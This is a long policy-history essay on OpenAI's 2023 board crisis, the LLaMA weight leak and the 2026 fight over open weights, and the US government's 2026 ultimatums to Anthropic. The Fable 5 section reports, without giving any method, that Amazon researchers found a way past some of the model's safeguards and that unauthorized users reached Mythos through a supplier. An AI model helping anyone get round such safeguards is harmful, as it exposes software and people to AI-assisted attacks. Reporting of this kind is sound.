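A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. A majority of directors could remove any other director without notice or a formal meeting.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, sat on its board. In testimony from October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because removal was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Then several directors left in quick succession. This left Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and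 the outsiders held four of the six seats, enough for a majority.

After some discussion, the outsiders asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his concerns. He put together a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outsiders, by disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman heard of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. The four then voted unanimously to dismiss Altman, as Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) recounts.

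The secrecy also left the case poorly checked. Sutskever believed what Murati told him and did not ask the other people involved. He suggested colleagues for the directors to interview but did not know whether anyone had spoken to them. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

### What the directors said, and what Altman said

In its public statement on the Friday, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner and McCauley gave more detail under oath. Toner described a pattern of behaviour, rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley said that Altman's conduct had led to repeated crises and that there were real doubts about whether the board could trust what he told it,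 according to Piedmont Exedra.

Toner and McCauley gave the example of ChatGPT's launch a year earlier, which they had learned about from Twitter. GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 documents from the case, also reports Altman's answer that the release was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. Altman accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about that release.

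Murati's evidence was more damaging. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also said he had once told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Futurism, *Under Oath*).

Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. He accepted that trust had broken down and that there had been "a big difference of opinion". A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal". This is a narrower finding than that the directors were wrong about his behaviour.

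The two sides agree that the relationship had failed and disagree mainly about Altman's intentions. OpenAI's 770 employees heard almost none of this in November 2023. The directors had collected the reasons for their decision to share with one another, but had prepared nothing comparable for the staff.

### Friday and Saturday

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired. The board told him at noon, California time, and published its statement immediately. Staff met at two. By that night Brockman had resigned, along with the head of research and a handful of others.

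Nadella pressed the directors for specifics but did not get clear answers, according to Courthouse News. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. But Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of staff had contacted Altman and Brockman to promise their loyalty and say they would resign.

Accounts differ on how much of this Altman organized. Altman has said that he was ready to accept the dismissal until other people fought back. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, contrasts this with an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which reported that Altman flew home on the day of the firing and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Lawyers, a communications consultant and the chief executive of Airbnb helped him there, and by his own account his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. McCauley testified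 that the board heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". The campaign began within hours of the firing, but it does not seem to have existed before that Friday.

Microsoft moved just as fast. Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning that he had an idea. By 8:25 that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion. Meanwhile, investors had reportedly drawn up a list of replacement directors.

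### The call with Anthropic

The board also looked for an ally that weekend. Sutskever testified that on Saturday, or possibly Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI staff, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

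Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Because this is one participant's memory, nearly two years later, of a plan he opposed, it is better evidence that the call took place than of which directors liked the plan most.

He could not say what the obstacles were, but Microsoft was probably one. An internal OpenAI memo from 2019 listed mergers among the major decisions that needed investors' approval, and Microsoft, which had supplied 85% of the money at that point, effectively had a veto. The directors could dismiss Altman without that approval, but they probably could not have merged the company with Anthropic.

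The proposed merger with Anthropic and Microsoft's new subsidiary were both improvised. The merger talks collapsed after a couple of calls, while Microsoft was ready to file the paperwork for its subsidiary within a day. Preparation cannot explain the difference, but Microsoft could set up a company without anyone else's consent and had the money to staff it.

### Sunday night and the employees' letter

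On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. The board had not agreed on a successor. Murati, the interim chief executive it had appointed, wanted to bring Altman back, and at least two technology executives reportedly turned the job down. That night the directors gave the job to Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that they stood by the dismissal.

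Around midnight in California, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new research group. He hedged the announcement by also writing, in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI. Nadella later testified that he had not wanted to hire them all, but that seeing them go to competitors would have been worse.

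Within hours a letter was circulating. Its signers told the board that it was incapable of overseeing OpenAI, and said they might resign and join the "newly announced Microsoft subsidiary". They said Microsoft had assured them that there were positions for everyone. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quotes both passages. According to PYMNTS, the signers also complained that the board had given no evidence for its allegations.

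The sentence about the subsidiary helps to date the letter, because nobody could have written it until Nadella's offer became public at about 3 a.m. on Monday in New York. An earlier version without that sentence may have circulated on Sunday. Shontell (2023) reported more than 500 signatures in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, published at 11:39 that morning. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that more than 700 of 770 employees, or nine in ten, had signed by 6:43 p.m., about sixteen hours after the offer became public.

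It is less clear who wrote the staff's letter. Shontell, the editor-in-chief of *Fortune*, "understood" that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft it, but did not name the firm. This is one journalist's understanding on the day, which is weaker than sworn evidence, but it is plausible because the investors stood to lose a great deal. If it is right, the staff had professional help, though that help was also given in a hurry.

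Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who sat on the board and was now threatening to leave unless it resigned. At the trial, he called his reversal "a Hail Mary" and said he made it because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

Some people probably signed because everyone around them had, as the experiments on hurried groups would predict. In 2024 Toner said that many employees had also feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The number of signatures does not show how many people signed for either reason, so the letter is better evidence of what the staff threatened to do than of what each of them believed.

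### Choosing a board by text message

On Tuesday Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed possible directors in a text thread. GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'* identifies the names the court had initially withheld. Scott emphatically rejected Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that both candidates had ties to Microsoft's competitors, that Altman's side had started the discussion, and that the board could have ignored his views.

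Altman eventually proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive whom investors had reportedly listed on Saturday; the economist Lawrence Summers; and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers too unpredictable. Altman didn't love the arrangement either, but asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number. Late that night OpenAI announced Altman's return.

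Microsoft was consulted on every candidate, which gave it a good deal of influence for an investor without a board seat. But it did not dictate the result, since it accepted a director whom its president had called too risky.

### Shares, computers and sixty more days

The board chose to act on November 17 without any outside deadline. Other people set the deadlines that followed. The markets would open on Monday, Microsoft could file its papers that morning, and *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported that staff were threatening to leave "imminently". The directors had the advantage of surprise on Friday but lost it by Monday, when the employees' response caught them off guard.

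They also had a text but not much of a coalition to support it. Sutskever testified that he had not dealt often with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before they began to discuss Altman. Altman, by contrast, had no plan for being fired, but he had been doing business with Nadella since 2016 and knew the investors well. His employees had no letter ready, but they already worked together, so they didn't need days to find allies, and a short letter takes only an hour or two to write.

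This counts against the simple claim that the side with a draft beats the side without one. A weaker version still holds, since existing contacts let Altman's side improvise quickly. But contacts alone don't explain why a letter from the staff could frighten the board. Money and bargaining power are better explanations for that.

OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares. Thrive Capital and perhaps other investors had offered to buy them at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, in a sale due to close in early December. Shontell judged the deal as good as dead without Altman. An employee who wanted the money therefore had a strong reason to want him back, whatever they thought of his honesty. (Sutskever said that he was not worried about his own shares that weekend, though his lawyer would not let him say what they were worth.)

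Microsoft's offer then made it less risky for employees to threaten to leave. In the terms of the agenda-setter model, it changed the fallback. If the board refused to give way, it might now be left with a company that had lost its staff as well as Altman, while its former employees carried on at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. Other employers were recruiting too, and the head of Salesforce publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay.

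The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft worked without anyone having to carry it out, so nobody knows how many would really have left. Staff regarded Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic, and many used the letter as a bargaining chip, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which relied on reporting by *Business Insider*. Microsoft was partly bluffing too, because OpenAI's collapse would have hurt it badly. Nadella testified at trial that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency" on OpenAI, according to GeekWire.

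The threat did not work equally well on every director. At a meeting after the dismissal, executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her position was at least coherent for a nonprofit whose purpose was safe AI, though many people thought the remark reckless, and a director who holds that position is hard to threaten. Sutskever thought that destroying the company would "definitely" not be consistent with the mission, and he was the director who changed sides.

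The directors used their authority to win some concessions. Altman and the letter's signers had wanted the whole board gone, but D'Angelo stayed, Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats, and Altman accepted an investigation. Not all of these concessions lasted. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new members, including the former Gates Foundation chief Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested in the text thread. Sutskever left OpenAI that May, and the company soon disbanded the team he had helped lead, which worked on controlling very powerful AI. In May 2026 Taylor, D'Angelo and Altman were still on the board.

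Sixty days of negotiation after the dismissal might have helped the directors somewhat. They could have explained themselves, interviewed the people Sutskever had suggested and found a chief executive whom the staff respected. Some signers might have changed their minds. But the employees would still have had shares to sell, and OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft's computers. Altman would probably have come back anyway, perhaps on terms less favourable to him.

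Sixty more days beforehand would have helped more, if the directors could have used them to win over Microsoft, the investors and a few senior staff. They could write a memo without Altman finding out, but they could hardly have recruited many allies in secret, because anyone they approached might have warned him. That seems to be why they did not tell Nadella in advance.

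## The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 and the defence of open weights since

OpenAI's board reversed Altman's dismissal within five days, but nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. Once enough people have copies, a government can punish whoever leaked the weights or forbid companies to use them, but it can't recover them. A leak therefore sets the shortest deadline of all, because officials have only the hours before copies spread too widely to collect, and they may not hear of the leak until those hours are over.

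Meta, which owns Facebook, lost control of its LLaMA model in a leak in early 2023. Three years later the Trump administration was reportedly considering limits on Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download. American technology companies published a joint letter against such limits within four days.

### Two clocks in 2023

Meta offered LLaMA on February 24, 2023, to researchers who applied for access. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that a user of the message board 4chan then posted a link to the whole set of models. CyberScoop reported that the link appeared on a Friday (March 3) and spread quickly. It used BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Somebody asked Meta to add the link to the model's official page.

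Meta sent copyright notices to have some of the copies taken down, but this did not affect the files people had already downloaded. A week after the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Three days later, a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that they had trained, for less than $600, to follow instructions.

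| Date in 2023 | Event | Days after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Meta offers LLaMA to approved researchers | −7 |
| March 3 | Someone posts the download link | 0 |
| March 10 | Gerganov publishes llama.cpp | 7 |
| March 13 | Stanford announces Alpaca | 10 |
| June 6 | Two senators write to Meta | 95 |
| July 18 | Meta releases Llama 2 openly | 137 |

The senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology. In their letter (Office of Senator Hawley, 2023), they asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, what risk assessments the company had done, how it had vetted researchers and what it had done to limit the damage. They wanted answers within nine days. They acknowledged that open models help research and competition, but warned that LLaMA would now "always be available to bad actors".

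Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Six weeks later Meta published the weights of Llama 2, the next version, for anyone to download and most companies to use commercially. The senators could embarrass Meta, but no law let them stop it. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst quoted in R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, called even the letter a form of intimidation.

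The developers had some of what a prepared coalition has, though it would be too simple to read the table as a race they won because they were organized. Gerganov had already written a similar program for a speech-recognition model, and it supplied much of the code for llama.cpp. Programmers who had never met could improve his work through GitHub, a site for sharing code, using habits they had learned on other projects.

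But they were hardly a coalition in the sense of people with working contacts and shared aims. The 4chan user, Gerganov and the Stanford team do not seem to have planned anything together, and the Stanford team, as academics, could have obtained LLaMA from Meta without the leak. They had similar interests and compatible tools, and they didn't need anyone's permission, so they had nobody to persuade and no text to agree on. The researcher who stopped WannaCry was in much the same position.

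The 95 days before the senators' letter are not good evidence that they were slow, either. By the time they could have written anything, no decision about LLaMA itself was left to make. A letter in March might have had more influence on Llama 2, but Meta owned that model and wanted to release it.

### What a government can still decide

People who disagree about open weights mostly agree that released weights cannot be recalled. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the companies' joint letter from July 2026, concedes that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" once released.

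The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. Models can be harder to find than equipment, because users can rename them, alter them and build them into other products, whose buyers may never learn where the models came from.

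Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still restrict the chips needed to train the next model, or regulate the companies that host the current one. Stanford's Alpaca showed on a small scale that closing a hosted service does not withdraw what has already been released. Stanford took the public demonstration offline soon after its launch in 2023 because of wrong answers and rising costs, but the code and training data stayed available to anyone who wanted to rebuild the model.

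Hosting also explains why the unauthorized use of Claude Mythos in April 2026 was less serious than the LLaMA leak. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, on April 7 and gave access only to selected companies. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and were reportedly not using the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems.

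These people used Mythos, but nobody reported that they had copied its weights. Anthropic could close their accounts and change the supplier's access, so the two-week delay did not make the damage permanent. Within two weeks of the LLaMA leak, other people had published both llama.cpp and Alpaca.

Developers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes a September advisory in which three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale since 2024. If a company then publishes the new model's weights, the copied abilities are as hard to withdraw as LLaMA's leaked weights.

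### Old drafts against a new letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems for much less money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, alleged that Moonshot had distilled it from one of Anthropic's models. On July 20, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that officials were reviving efforts to restrict such models.

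Those officials already had drafts. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which bars American firms from dealing with listed companies without a licence. It also circulated draft rules based on its supply-chain powers, and the White House considered an order making American hosts liable for security breaches. Colleagues who opposed regulation stopped all three measures. Some of those opponents had left by July 2026, and Kimi K3 gave supporters of restrictions a reason to try again. This is close to what Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts.

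The other side was newer to the fight but organized quickly. On Wednesday, July 22, the Little Tech Association, a trade group for startups, wrote to President Trump and other officials on behalf of nearly 200 companies. Its executive director, Harry Godfrey, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". One member predicted that hundreds of companies would fail if they had to pay for American models instead, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. That member has an obvious interest in cheap models, and the estimate is probably too high.

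The association was at most a few weeks old. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists its launch that month among the industry's news, along with a policy agenda and four bills it supported. The agenda was mainly about competition with the dominant technology platforms. When the reports of a ban appeared, the association's members already had a lobbying group prepared for a different dispute and could use it for this one with little trouble.

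The larger companies followed on Friday, July 24, with the open letter, whose 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the Linux Foundation. They asked policymakers to pay for shared computing and datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They never mentioned China or Kimi, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Three days later, several of them announced another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance.

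Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with steering the letter. The letter does not mention Kimi, which would make sense if someone had written most of it before July, but the signers also had a political reason not to be seen defending Chinese companies. Either way, contacts probably mattered more than the text, because three pages of principles do not take long to write if the people who must approve them already agree. Y Combinator and Replit, which both signed the letter, belonged to the Little Tech Association. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation had argued for open software for decades.

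Google and OpenAI signed the letter that weekend. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as Anthropic's ally on the issue. By August 3 more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic had not.

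### Why Anthropic did not sign

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision in a company post a few days after the letter. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights. An unnamed source had told Axios that the leading labs "or their allies" proposed such a ban to the administration every three to five months. The statements conflict only if Anthropic was one of those labs, and the source did not name any.

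Amodei argues that a ban would not address the two dangers that worry him most. One is that an authoritarian government builds the strongest models and uses them for war or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. The other is that attackers use a capable model to hack systems or make biological weapons. Forbidding American businesses to use the model would not stop these attackers, who are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

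He agreed with much of the companies' letter, including its points on competition and customers' control over their own data, but objected to the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. That may be true of software, where a defender can patch a flaw in days. He argued that in biology an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. He thought tests before release should settle such questions.

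Anthropic sells closed models, so compulsory testing might also help its business. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, has warned for years that rules of this kind protect the largest companies from competition. The signers had business reasons too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and the startups wanted cheap models. These interests are a reason to check each side's arguments, but they don't show which side is right, and Amodei's point about who would obey a ban doesn't depend on what Anthropic sells.

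### What Washington decided

The administration did not ban Chinese models. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" in July. In early August the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models before release that excluded open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October. In November the administration restricted China's remote access to advanced American chips, which affects future models more than published ones.

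On November 20, AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that officials were discussing a milder rule that would require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. The officials hoped to discourage use without new restrictions "that could anger industry or Beijing".

That phrase is some of the better evidence that the companies had influence, though it gives Beijing equal weight. Concern about Beijing also predated the letter. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June, a month before the letter, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, and the administration held back to avoid friction. But on the day of the letter, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out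 for Open-Weight AI Models* that some listings seemed certain. Either that forecast was wrong or something, possibly the letter, changed officials' minds.

A short deadline explains very little here. Nobody had set a date for a decision, and almost four months after the letter there was still no ban. The companies were defending the existing situation, so they only needed the administration to do nothing. Their opponents had drafts from 2025 and sympathetic officials, but they needed somebody to act. The companies therefore had the easier job, as opponents of gun control did after Sandy Hook.

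### When a ban is the only answer ready

The companies may find it harder to defend open weights in a real emergency. Two days before the open letter, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warned in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a crackdown could become the default response to a dangerous open model. A government reviewing a closed model can count the developer's safeguards in the model's favour, but with an open model it has to assume that attackers will remove them. If officials have no tests designed for that, no agreed standard for passing and no other defences, security agencies can easily persuade political leaders that prohibition is their only choice.

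This is the agenda-setter problem from Romer and Rosenthal's model, with a ban as the only proposal ready. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that officials cannot invent standards "at the eleventh hour". They want CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to expand and develop evaluations for open models now. They suggest that people who dislike regulation have the most to gain from this, since a narrow measure prepared in advance could compete with a ban.

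Events since July have not confirmed the prediction. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open model with strong hacking capabilities. The House committees report that an American developer later judged Z.ai's newest model comparable to an early version of Mythos at building complete attacks. They also cite reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks. Washington banned neither model. But Leicht and Phillips-Robins had a worse scare in mind, and none of these events caused a disaster in the United States.

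Their remedy also has a timing problem. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, on July 8, which was 22 days after the company published the weights. The findings could guide companies deciding whether to use the model, but they came too late to affect its release. Z.ai chose to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model with selected security partners, and then published them. The American government had no power to make it wait longer, and had already put the company on the Entity List under its earlier name, Zhipu.

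## Two US government ultimatums to Anthropic in 2026

American officials argued for months about Chinese open-weight models and banned none of them. They moved much faster against Anthropic, an American company. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave the company three days to accept new contract terms, and in June, by Anthropic's account, officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw its two strongest models. Anthropic did neither, and the government penalized it both times within days or hours.

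In February both sides had known for weeks what they were arguing about, but in June hardly anyone outside the government and a few companies knew a decision was coming until officials had made it. The June dispute is therefore the better test of the effects of a very short deadline.

### Three days from the Pentagon

The US military had used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the same court's later account of the dispute. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contract still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth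 told officials to put "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company accept such a term by Friday. Anthropic refused on Thursday.

Between that Friday and March 3, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). No American company had been designated a supply-chain risk before. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Claude.

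OpenAI announced its own agreement that Friday night, within hours of the deadline. It accepted all lawful uses while setting out limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract like that takes more than one evening to settle, so the two sides had evidently been talking before Anthropic's time ran out. Within days OpenAI revised the wording on domestic surveillance, and Sam Altman conceded that the company had hurried. OpenAI's contacts and willingness to sign were enough to secure a deal quickly, even though the text was unfinished.

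The Pentagon had its text ready in the January clause, but having a second supplier probably helped it more, because a buyer that can replace a vendor the same day loses less by carrying out its threat. Sixty more days would probably not have changed Anthropic's answer, since neither side had given way nine months later. On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum that made the Pentagon's position a wider policy. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the memorandum as requiring military and intelligence agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly kept its access to Anthropic's Mythos model under a waiver.

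The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic has had to fight in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in March and again on August 27, when she set aside the designation before her and called the government's record "slim". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) presents the Pentagon's case that a military cannot plan properly if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

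In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The judges had agreed to hurry, but they ruled 23 days after the deadline for removing Claude. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing among other things that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. If the September ruling stands, an official who declares a supplier an urgent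 risk can act before hearing the supplier's response.

### Project Glasswing

Relations improved for a while in April, when Anthropic consulted national security agencies about who should get access to Mythos, which it was withholding from general release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave 12 launch partners early access so they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them. These were American technology and financial companies whose systems other businesses depend on. They included Amazon and Microsoft, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, the fullest account of the June crisis. About 40 more software companies joined later.

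Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge of the government's response to Mythos, largely because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system. In April he and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. So by June, a company worried about Mythos knew which cabinet member to call, although a different department ran export controls.

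Through Glasswing, Amazon had used the model for two months and presumably had a good idea of what any safeguards on a public version would have to block. This also made Amazon a believable witness. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, later described the company that raised the alarm as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. But Amazon was also credible because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. People outside Glasswing could test the public version, called Fable 5, too. A researcher without connections could have found the same weakness, but probably could not have told the treasury secretary about it that day.

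The programme also caused the first quarrel over exports. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 further organizations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 others also had access, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that *Wired* identified the company as SK Telecom, which denies ties to China. Anthropic cut off the carrier's access when the government asked, days before the June crisis.

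### A power written for other exports

On June 2 Trump had signed an executive order that asked developers to submit their strongest models for a voluntary review before release. The order gave officials no way to remove a model already on sale, but the Commerce Department had an older power that might allow it.

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, explains how these export controls work in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of technology as well as goods. The department's rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Normally the department would have to propose a new restriction and invite public comment, but it can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters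 to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Nobody had used export controls against an AI model before, and the law was poorly suited to it. When people use a model through a website or an app, its weights stay on the developer's servers, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to cover remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that members doubted existing law covered it. Rozenshtein still found the legal basis plausible, and stronger than the one for the supply-chain label. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter stood on "very shaky legal ground".

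The letter was also quick to issue because few people had to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He explained that licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but these letters do not require those departments' formal approval (S&P Global, 2026).

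Officials had apparently considered export controls before Fable came out. *The Washington Post* reported on June 15 that the NSA had been pressing for emergency controls (summarized in Kim, *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, 2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials say they first threatened Anthropic with such controls a couple of weeks earlier, over the Korean company's access. A source close to Anthropic says it revoked that access without any threat.

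All of this became public after the controls took effect, mostly through anonymous officials who had an interest in seeming deliberate. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the *Post*. It also suggests that the directive was already "locked and loaded", which is more than the reports support. The reports are decent evidence that officials had discussed the option, but they do not mention a written draft.

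### From Tuesday's release to Friday night

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners, but had much stronger safeguards so that the public could use it. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release, and a source close to the company says it warned officials of the date several times and heard no objection.

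Within two days, Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call arranged for another purpose, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent. He spoke to Bessent that day and added that he was worried about every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's.

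Herrera and Nolan got that version, in which chance plays a large part, from two people familiar with Amazon. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, cite a person who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Both accounts could be true if officials had asked for feedback and Jassy gave it on the first convenient call. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. It does not name them, and there is no evidence that they planned the calls together.

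The times for Friday, June 12, come partly from people on one side or the other:

| Eastern time | Event | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, cyber director Sean Cairncross and others meet about Fable | Officials |
| Morning | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw it | Officials |
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Amodei | Anthropic's side |
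| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Anthropic's side |
| By about 1:15 p.m. | Amodei is on the phone to senior officials | Anthropic's side |
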